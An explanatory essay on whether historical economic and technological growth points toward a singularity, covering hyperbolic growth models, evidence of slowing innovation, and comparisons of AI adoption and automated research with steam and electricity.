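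As Roodman notes, the narrow range doesn't allow for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. It also ignores how fast the economy was growing in 2019. On a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 per cent a year. If the curve starts from that rate instead, the date moves to about 2070. Von Foerster's equation failed in the same way, because world population was still close to his curve after its growth rate had fallen well below the rate the curve predicted.

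Roodman did not choose the equation only because it fits. It is a special case of standard growth models, provided that output can increase every input, including technology. He gives an example in which an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In each generation it adds as many units to every input as it produced, and better technology multiplies what the other inputs produce:

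| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Growth since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9 times |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49 times |

If technology stayed at one unit, output would double every generation. Robert Solow avoided runaway growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman's example assumes that both grow faster as output rises. For labour, this stopped being true when richer families began to have fewer children.

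Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could go sharply up or down, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

### Was the Industrial Revolution on the curve?

On Roodman's graph, which stretches both axes so that hyperbolic growth is a straight line, the farming and industrial revolutions are barely visible. He also tested the equation by refitting it to data ending in 1700 and simulating the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the test for other dates, using only the data before each one. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the simulations for 1870 already reflected the fast growth before 1820.

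If the equation were right, each result would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and the chance of three consecutive results above 90 per cent among his 14 dates would be about 1 per cent. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his equation is not flexible enough to account for it.

The AI Impacts page *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) appears to disagree, reporting that the Industrial Revolution was almost perfectly on trend in a graph of doubling time against the size of the economy. But AI Impacts calls this "very crude" and says it has not investigated the question. Growth rates in the record span five orders of magnitude, so on a logarithmic scale doubling the growth rate moves a point by only about 6 per cent of the graph's height, and a large historical break could easily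 look like noise.

The group's longer analysis, *Historical economic growth trends*, also used De Long's figures and found growth equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75, close to Roodman's estimate. The projected date of infinite output depended on which period the data came from. It was between 1700 and 2000 using data from the years 0 to 500, around 2100 using data from 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century using data from 1300 to 1950. These dates are fairly close together given how poor the data are, but two of the three periods gave dates that have already passed, so those curves failed as forecasts.

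The physicist Ron Nielsen denies that there was any take-off to explain. In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017), he plotted the reciprocals of population and output, as Yakovenko later did for population, using historical data from the economist Angus Maddison. He found the straight lines that mark hyperbolic growth with B = 1, with no bend around 1800. Nielsen argues that economists invented separate explanations for an age of stagnation and an age of growth because they were misled by the shape of a hyperbola, which looks flat for a long time and then steep. His main target is Unified Growth Theory, in which the economist Oded Galor tries to explain both ages and the transition between them. Nielsen accepts that technology and living conditions changed dramatically, but says this did not affect the path of growth.

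His warning about the shape of a hyperbola is correct, but an industrial break is hard to see on a reciprocal graph. World output in 2019 was about 100 times that of 1820, so its reciprocal is only one-hundredth as high, and everything that happened in between is squeezed into the bottom of the graph. Even so, the slope of Yakovenko's population graph changes around 1700.

Nielsen finds breaks elsewhere with his own method. Africa's population followed one hyperbola until about 1870 and then a much faster one. On the constants he gives, the first curve would have become infinite around 2507 and the second around 2002. He also reports a shift to slower growth in world population between about 500 BC and AD 500. If one region's growth can jump from one curve to another, a smooth world total doesn't show that the same process operated everywhere. Britain's growth, for instance, sped up before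 most of the world industrialised.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the early figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether the record is good enough to show a curve at all. He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas is the usual source, joked that they hadn't often "pulled numbers out of the sky."

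A modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to explain the acceleration before modern times in Kremer's series. The series puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 240 million, growth averaged about 0.04 per cent a year in both periods.

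Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He added that innovation probably mattered less in farming societies than Kremer assumed, because much of their growth came from clearing land and the spread of crops and animals. Industrial societies also differ from farming ones in energy, transport, education and organised research, so he found it natural that they grow at a different speed.

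Replying under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but pointed out that dropping them also removes some of the best evidence against a smooth curve. He objected that a model with several steps has more constants to adjust, so it should fit much better before anyone prefers it. He also argued that growth increased gradually over the centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a few exponentials fit this pattern badly. Garfinkel answered that a single transition could easily take centuries to spread across the world, and that nobody should expect it to look like a sum of exponentials.

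Roodman thought that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that the growth rate is exactly proportional to output (B = 1), when any B above zero makes output infinite in finite time. Garfinkel had reported that the exponent B lies between −0.2 and 0.5 in population data up to 1700. That range includes exponential growth (B = 0), but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55, so it is hard to distinguish the two with these data.

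Roodman's mathematical point is right, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the evidence. There are no reliable figures before 1500, so the case for a positive B rests mostly on a few recent centuries, the same ones in which Garfinkel would place his single transition.

Roodman also argued that steps do not rule out a singularity. If modes keep arriving and each is more than 100 times as fast as the last, the one after Hanson's next mode would double output in hours and the one after that in minutes. The lengths of the modes would add up to a finite time, as the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola do. Hanson's steps also resemble a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, and 7.6 times under farming before the rate doubled 7.2 times. Averaged over whole steps, the growth rate doubled about 0.9 times for each doubling of output,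 which is a B of about 0.9.

### A slowdown since 1960

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the long acceleration was real but ended around 1960. He plotted how long the world economy took to double, and found that until then the doubling times had shrunk along a line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. He thought falling birth rates had broken the feedback in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. Extra output went instead into higher incomes and into machines, which could not invent things as people did.

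On this view, the Industrial Revolution was when output began to grow faster than population could, so people became richer instead of more numerous. It did not speed up total output beyond the existing trend. Alexander himself warned that this reading depends on heavily transformed graphs and on ignoring many outliers. For Britain alone, the curve fits only from about 1650 to 1850.

One reader objected that Alexander had plotted dates as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. With 2050 or 2100 as the reference year, a straight line passes through nearly all the points. Alexander replied with a graph of doubling time against the size of the economy, which needs no reference year and shows the same slowdown.

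The slowdown is also clear from growth rates. World output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, a little over three doublings. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled, but it fell from about 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to less than 4. Farming societies took more than 2,000 years to double their output three times. Measured in doublings, the recent slowdown has therefore lasted long enough that it is harder to dismiss as chance than a flat millennium in antiquity. In Roodman's test, too, all four dates since 1990 came out low.

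Hanson's blended model has predicted growth little better. In his model, the industrial transition reached its midpoint in 2020, when growth should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, with output doubling every 12 or 13 years. By his formula, output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

### Different futures from the same past

| Model | Around 1800 | If the pattern continues |
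|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hyperbola | One point on a smooth curve | Infinite output in 2004 |
| Hanson's added exponentials | The start of two quick steps | A new mode that doubles output every 20 days to 4 years |
| Hanson's blended modes | A slow step | A new mode that doubles output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Roodman's equation | Unusually fast growth on one curve | Infinite output, most likely around 2047 |
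| Garfinkel's single transition | A step that may never recur | No reason to expect another acceleration |
| Alexander's interrupted curve | Growth begins to make people richer | Steady growth, unless something replaces population |

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used Roodman's projection to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky (2021) asked how much of his argument would hold if the accelerating curve was wrong. He thought Hanson's steps were the best replacement and also implied a good chance of explosive growth this century. He conceded that there is no strong reason to expect the steps to follow a regular pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without the curve.

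Karnofsky has a stronger case for a more limited claim, that a growth explosion would not break a long-standing pattern of constant growth. Growth has been roughly constant only in recent times, and both the curve and the steps include at least one enormous acceleration. Predicting an explosion therefore does not require the very high standard of proof that people sometimes demand on the grounds that growth is constant. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* similarly argues that because growth has become much faster over history and nobody fully understands why, one should give some probability to its happening again.

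That is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it doesn't indicate when the change would come. Roodman's curve at least ties the timing to the present growth rate, so every decade of ordinary growth counts against it. A theory of steps is much harder to test before the next step arrives. By Hanson's count of total output, the next growth mode was already due in 1996, but the farming mode lasted more than 6,000 years before another replaced it.

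## Has invention kept speeding up since 1970?

World output has grown more slowly since the 1960s than the accelerating curves predict, but output measures invention only indirectly. Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in 2045, argues that technical progress is still accelerating, based on computers and lists of historical milestones. Other researchers have counted inventions, patents and scientists and found a slowdown, in one case starting in the nineteenth century.

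### Vinge's forecast and Kurzweil's law

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than the estimate assumed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the day. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate its increasingly complex design work.

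The clock speed of ordinary processors has risen little since about 2005, but manufacturers have kept adding transistors and running more processors in parallel, so total computing power has kept growing.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extended the argument from computers to all technology. He argued that progress speeds up because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth method in computing and expected them to reach their limits by 2019.

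He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure seems to count each decade at the rate reached at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The difference between the two totals hardly matters, because nobody has defined a "year of progress".

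Doubling every ten years is only exponential growth, and Kurzweil says progress will merely look infinite to people with unenhanced minds. He gets his dates from forecasts of computing power. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, notes that he has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 a machine will be able to do everything a human can.

Kurzweil made a stronger claim about computing, that the speed a dollar buys had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This acceleration did not continue, at least for graphics processors, the chips that run most artificial intelligence. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, found in 2022 that these chips' computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Over 15 years that is a 64-fold improvement, whereas doubling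 every year would have given a 33,000-fold one. Their figure leaves out circuits specialised for artificial intelligence, which improved faster.

### How the milestone chart works

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) of milestones in evolution and history. The chart plots how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The dates below come from Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Each is an average for a cluster of events, which is why agriculture appears too early.

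| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 0.43 |
| Writing and the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 0.63 |
| Printing and the Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 0.59 |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 0.55 |
| Electricity, cars, modern physics | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

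Each gap is roughly half the age of the event, so on these scales the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil takes the line as proof of continual acceleration, from the first living cells to the computer.

The chart's straight line does not match his own estimate that progress doubles every ten years, which would appear as a curve. The chart measures time back from the present. If each gap is half the time left until then, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present, which makes the growth hyperbolic with a singularity at that date.

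The points fall along a straight line partly because of how the chart is constructed. The gap between an event and the next one on the list can't be longer than the first event's age, because both happened before the present. Any list that includes a few events from every era will therefore produce points just below the diagonal.

The line can appear even without any acceleration. Suppose people make one important invention every ten years for 10,240 years. A historian knows less about older inventions and so lists fewer of them, choosing those from 10, 20, 40, 80 years ago and so on, back to 10,240.

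| Listed invention, years ago | Years until the next listed invention |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 |
| 5,120 | 2,560 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 |
| … | … |
| 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 |

Every gap is exactly half the age, so the points form a straight line. The list contains 11 of the 1,024 inventions. The pace of invention never changed, so the line reflects how the historian chose the 11.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that such charts always put the break at the moment when someone draws them. A historian who followed the same rule in 1800 would have drawn a line that ended in 1800. The real milestones support his argument, because measuring from 1800 instead of 2000 makes almost no difference to the age of the first stone tools, and only the last few points move noticeably.

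### Fifteen lists

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit his argument. He combined 15 lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend.

Modis had collected those 15 lists for his own articles, and he pointed out in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that they were not independent sources. One had come without dates, which he added himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and the fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others. One list came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class.

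The twelve remaining independent lists are still a fair answer to the charge that Kurzweil chose his own events. But if all the compilers know recent history better than ancient history, combining their lists averages out their individual biases but not the one they share. Modis conceded in 2012 that fading memory alone could explain the pattern.

Modis's main objection was that growth in nature follows logistic curves, or S-curves. He fitted a logistic curve to the amount of change at each of 28 milestones, and it did only slightly better than an exponential. He thought this was weak evidence, but the two curves differed more in their forecasts than in how well they fitted the data.

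| Future milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The second curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years, so it goes to infinity at a finite date. It predicted that a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared.

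The runaway curve clearly failed, because milestones comparable to the printing press do not arrive every six days. Whether there has been any milestone since the internet is a matter of judgement, and gene editing or programs that write fluent text might qualify. Modis's S-curves have also produced wrong forecasts. In 2012 he wrote that American internet use had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent.

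### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, drew the opposite conclusion from a much longer list in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873, early in the period that Smil considers the greatest break in technology. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. As a check, he counted patents granted to Americans per head of the US population and found that the rate peaked in 1916.

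Huebner's rate is the number of innovations a year divided by world population, which grew 3.8-fold during the twentieth century. Even if the number of innovations a year had tripled in that time, his rate would have fallen by a fifth. He acknowledged that there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. The total is the better guide to how fast technology advances, since everyone can use the same idea. The rate per head is closer to a measure of how hard it is to invent something new.

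His estimate of 85 per cent depends on the bell-shaped curve he chose, which has to fall back towards zero. The patent figures do not fit such a curve very well. According to Reason (2005), patents per head had dropped to half their peak rate by 1985 but recovered to three-quarters of it by 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that changes in patent law also affect these numbers.

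The list of events may omit recent inventions whose importance had not yet been recognised, which would exaggerate the decline. But it also includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, which would hide some of it. The Adam Smith Institute reports that Woodley compared Huebner's index with three others in 2012 and found that they agreed well. The decline is therefore unlikely to result from one book's selection of events, though historians who rely on the same earlier works can make the same omissions.

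### American productivity since 1970

Robert Gordon measured the effect of inventions on the economy instead of counting them. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimated how fast total factor productivity (TFP) had grown in the United States.

| Period | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

After 1970, American productivity growth averaged about a third of its earlier rate, and the spread of the internet raised it for only ten years. If the earlier rate had continued, productivity in 2014 would have been about 70 per cent higher than it was. Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that the great inventions of 1870–1970 could happen only once, such as bringing running water into houses and raising the speed of travel from that of a horse to that of a jet.

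Official statistics miss many benefits of free services such as online maps and search engines, but the economist Chad Syverson found in 2017 that the missing benefits were far too small to explain the slowdown after 2004. By 2015 the slowdown was costing the United States nearly $3 trillion of output a year, more than even generous estimates of those benefits.

Growth in output per hour has picked up recently in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in January 2026 that output per hour in American business, excluding farms, grew at an annual rate of 4.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.9 per cent in the third. But it fell in the first quarter, so the increase over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025 was only 1.9 per cent. That is above the average for 2007–19, about 1.5 per cent, but slightly below the average since 1947, about 2.1 per cent. Two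 strong quarters are too few to establish a new trend, and output per hour can also rise without new inventions, when firms buy more equipment.

### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technical progress into two parts:

growth rate of technology = number of researchers × research productivity

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) gives the growth rate as 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to an increase of 41 per cent from one year to the next. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, each doubling took on average some 15 per cent more researchers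 than the one before.

These figures give an estimate of φ in Sandberg's rule, in which a fixed research effort increases knowledge X at the speed gXᵠ. The growth rate per researcher fell 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, so φ is about 0.8, below the 1 needed for exponential growth. Even in the technology that Kurzweil and Vinge relied on most, the growth rate would have fallen without a growing workforce.

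Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry and product they examined. According to Conversable Economist (2020), they also found that the number of researchers in the United States multiplied while productivity growth across the economy rose and fell only slightly. According to the blog Nintil, a later study found that ideas were getting harder to find outside the United States too.

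Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Some of the chip makers' spending went on goals other than fitting more transistors on a chip. But only a very large error could account for all of an 18-fold increase.

Kurzweil could accept most of this, since his law already includes growing investment in successful technologies. The disagreement is about how long that investment can keep growing, because the number of human researchers cannot rise faster than the population forever. Machines that design machines, as Good described, could get around that limit.

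### Breakthrough patents and disruptive papers

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy, uses the wording of American patents since 1840 to look for important inventions. It defines a breakthrough as a patent that differs from earlier ones but resembles many later ones. Breakthroughs came in waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980.

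These waves fit neither Huebner's single peak nor a smooth acceleration. The latest wave is the hardest to compare with the others, because around 1980 American courts made it easier to patent software and genetic inventions.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk called a work disruptive if later works cite it without also citing its sources, which suggests that it replaced them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score among 45 million papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

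Part of the fall came from faulty records. In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024), Holst and colleagues showed that a paper whose references are missing from the database scores 1 if anyone cites it, because the database lists no references for later work to share. Such records are more common among older papers, so they inflated the early averages. Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remains when these records are excluded, but its size is still disputed.

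Even if average disruptiveness really fell, major discoveries may not have become rarer. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. The total number of papers grew enormously over the same period, so the average had to fall. On this evidence, science produced major breakthroughs at a steady pace, even as the number of researchers grew greatly.

### Better devices in a slower economy

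The number of transistors on a chip rose about four-million-fold between 1970 and 2014, assuming one doubling every two years. American TFP rose by about a third over the same period, on Gordon's figures. Both can be right, because Kurzweil measures the performance of particular devices and Gordon measures the effect of all technology on the whole economy.

Suppose computing makes up 2 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes 20 per cent cheaper every year. It then adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth. After 20 years, a unit of computing costs little more than a hundredth of what it did, but if computing still makes up 2 per cent of costs, it adds the same 0.4 points. To add more, its price must fall faster or it must take up a larger share of costs.

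The answer also depends on which technology is measured. Airliners are hardly faster than they were in the 1960s. Computing was the great success of the period, so it is not representative of technology as a whole.

Kurzweil and Vinge expected computers to take over more and more human work, which would remove the limit in this example. Trends in chips can help predict when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but not how much human work it will replace.

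## The historical cases in the dispute over artificial intelligence, 2010–2026

Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, according to company figures quoted in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Vinge and Kurzweil had expected computers to take over such work and a singularity to follow. Some of their critics answer that the singularity already happened in the age of steam, and others that AI will spread as gradually as electricity did. People who fear runaway AI more often cite the atomic bomb.

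### A singularity that ended in 1918

Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, wrote that the singularity is what we call the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but supported it with a checklist of six features that can be compared with the historical record.

| Shalizi's feature | The record |
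|---|---|
| Exponential but unpredictable growth of technology | British steam power doubled every 11 to 17 years from 1760 to 1907; forecasts had mixed success |
| Disorienting change in human life | England went from about 30% urban in 1801 to about 80% by the 1890s |
| End of the old limits of space and time | Trains tripled the speed of travel from London to Bristol; the first Atlantic cable equalled about 2,000 years of earlier progress |
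| Fusion of people and machines | Factory hands worked at the pace of the engine |
| Vast, inhuman systems for processing information | Markets and bureaucracies grew, but both are older than steam |
| A drive in those systems to expand | Trade and colonial empires spread over most of the world |

Shalizi's claims about towns and travel are well supported, but he is only half right about prediction. Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal power and got the future wrong, but Ivan Bloch predicted trench warfare from the range of rifles, and some engineers of the 1890s foresaw the electric factory. The fusion of people and machines is a metaphor that would apply equally well to a water mill or a smartphone, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

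Shalizi's list omits superhuman minds, which Vinge thought essential. In their place he puts the market and the large bureaucracy, "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". He still distrusts grander visions, and in *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on human-level AI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

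The closing date of 1918 is the weakest item. American factory productivity began its great surge in 1919, and most American homes got electricity after that. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees that the great break is in the past but divides it into two stages. British industry opened up the possibilities in the first, from 1750 to 1870, and the patterns of modern life took shape in the second, from 1870 to 2010. He argues that the economy changed too slowly before 1800 to matter much to the history of any one century, and that since about 1750 it has driven the rest of history. But he calls the transformation incomplete, since only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000.

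In *The Singularity Is Over*, Mason endorses Shalizi's list and adds that "by any reasonable metric" the past half-century brought slower innovation than any other since the end of the eighteenth century. This claim is inconsistent with at least one reasonable metric, total factor productivity, which grew by about 0.6 per cent a year in the United States between 1970 and 2014, on Gordon's figures, compared with about 0.3 per cent a year in Britain between 1800 and the 1850s, on Crafts's.

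If Shalizi and DeLong are right that the largest break so far is over, another is less likely only if that one used something up, as Gordon thinks the great inventions did. Otherwise it mainly shows that such breaks can happen. Estimates of how often they happen depend on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. By Hanson's count, the farming age lasted more than 6,000 years. If breaks come at random about once in that time, the chance of one in the next 20 years is about 0.3 per cent. But his two completed ages each lasted about eight doublings, and the latest doubling took only 19 years. If the chance of a break is one in eight per doubling, the chance over the same 20 years is about 12 per cent. Two past breaks are too few to show which measure is better.

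### Slow diffusion and the example of electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may transform the economy. They call it normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, in contrast to hopes and fears that treat it as a separate species. According to a course page at Aalborg University, they expect its effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep it under human control.

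The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating stages that people often run together. In slides of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of methods, the innovation that turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people first adopt the products and then adapt to them. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. A high test score measures the model, which is still a long way from a useful product. American factory owners went through the same stages with electricity. They had reliable electric motors decades before most of them rebuilt their factories to suit.

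News about models is therefore poor evidence for or against the thesis. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had been won over by the disappointment that they might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute it.

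Adoption figures are a better test. In answer to one question in a US Census Bureau survey, about 18 per cent of American firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. Steam and electricity took much longer to reach a similar level.

| Technology | Level reached | Years since its start |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 21% of industrial power, 1800 | 88, from Newcomen's engine |
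| Electric motors in US factories | 25% of drive capacity, 1909 | 26, from the first motor to drive machinery |
| Electricity in US homes | 24% of homes, 1917 | 35, from Pearl Street |
| AI in US firms | 22% of firms, 2026 | Under 4, from ChatGPT |

The comparison overstates the speed of AI adoption in two ways. It starts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although AI research began in the 1950s and companies were using machine learning long before ChatGPT. It also counts a firm in full if the firm uses AI for a single task, whereas the figures for steam and motors measure how much of the work the machines did.

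The cotton mills of North Carolina are a closer match, because those figures also include any business that used the technology at all. The share of mills with electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926, or 3.7 percentage points a year. The Census figures imply a faster rise for AI, about 6 points a year, but a mill had to buy motors and wiring, while a firm can start using AI with a subscription. Low cost also helps explain why, by OpenAI's count, 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT by October 2025, less than three years after its release.

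According to news reports from August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was above $40 billion. Their combined revenue equals about a third of 1 per cent of American output, although both companies also sell abroad. The owners of British steam engines received about 2.2 per cent of national income between 1870 and 1910. Measured by revenue, AI is still a small part of the economy, as steam was in 1800, but AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year.

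The effect on productivity is smaller still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. That gain, nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, would exceed steam's peak contribution to British labour productivity growth.

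The record so far mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. People have taken up AI quickly, but its economic effects have been slow to appear. This doesn't establish that AI will continue to resemble electricity. The newsletter writer oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier technologies.

A technology can also spread slowly through the economy but quickly among the people who improve it. Heavy users of power near American hydroelectric plants gained from electricity within about a decade, long before the gains appeared in national figures. AI companies are in a similar position now. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). If AI speeds up AI research, these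 companies can benefit without waiting for other industries to adapt.

### Machines as researchers

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. An AI system that could do research would restore it, because a company could spend its income on chips, run more copies of the system, and get more ideas without more people.

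Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers are behind the biggest advances, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with an AI system as capable as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

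In growth models like those of Charles Jones, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to that of research effort. As a rough estimate, if human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, research effort would have to grow by almost 50 per cent a year for technology to advance ten times as fast indefinitely. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has more than tripled each year. That is fast enough, provided chips can replace researchers in every part of the work.

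Many economists doubt that they can. If a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, an AI that writes code instantly only makes the project twice as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work 100 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project speeds up about ninefold, and no further improvement in the AI can speed it up more than tenfold. This is the argument of Aghion and colleagues about essential tasks that are hard to improve, applied to research. James Watt had a similar problem when a lack of accurately made cylinders delayed his improved engine.

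Experiments may be the slow part of AI research. By one estimate, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. A study of whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

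The easiest improvements may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. Such robots would speed up the harvest at first, then leave the upper branches to people.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a formal model of this feedback and tried to measure it. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests. The loop has three links:

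1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. On past data, algorithms that are 10 per cent more efficient add about 0.6 points to the index.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 9 per cent more effort per point at most, so 0.6 points add about 5.5 per cent.
3. More research effort improves the algorithms. Since both have recently about tripled each year, the researchers assume that a 10 per cent gain in efficiency must bring 10 per cent more effort if algorithms are to go on improving at the same percentage rate.

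The loop returns 5.5 per cent but would need to return 10, so the rate of improvement would gradually fall unless companies kept adding staff and chips. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each index point added about 15 per cent to research effort.

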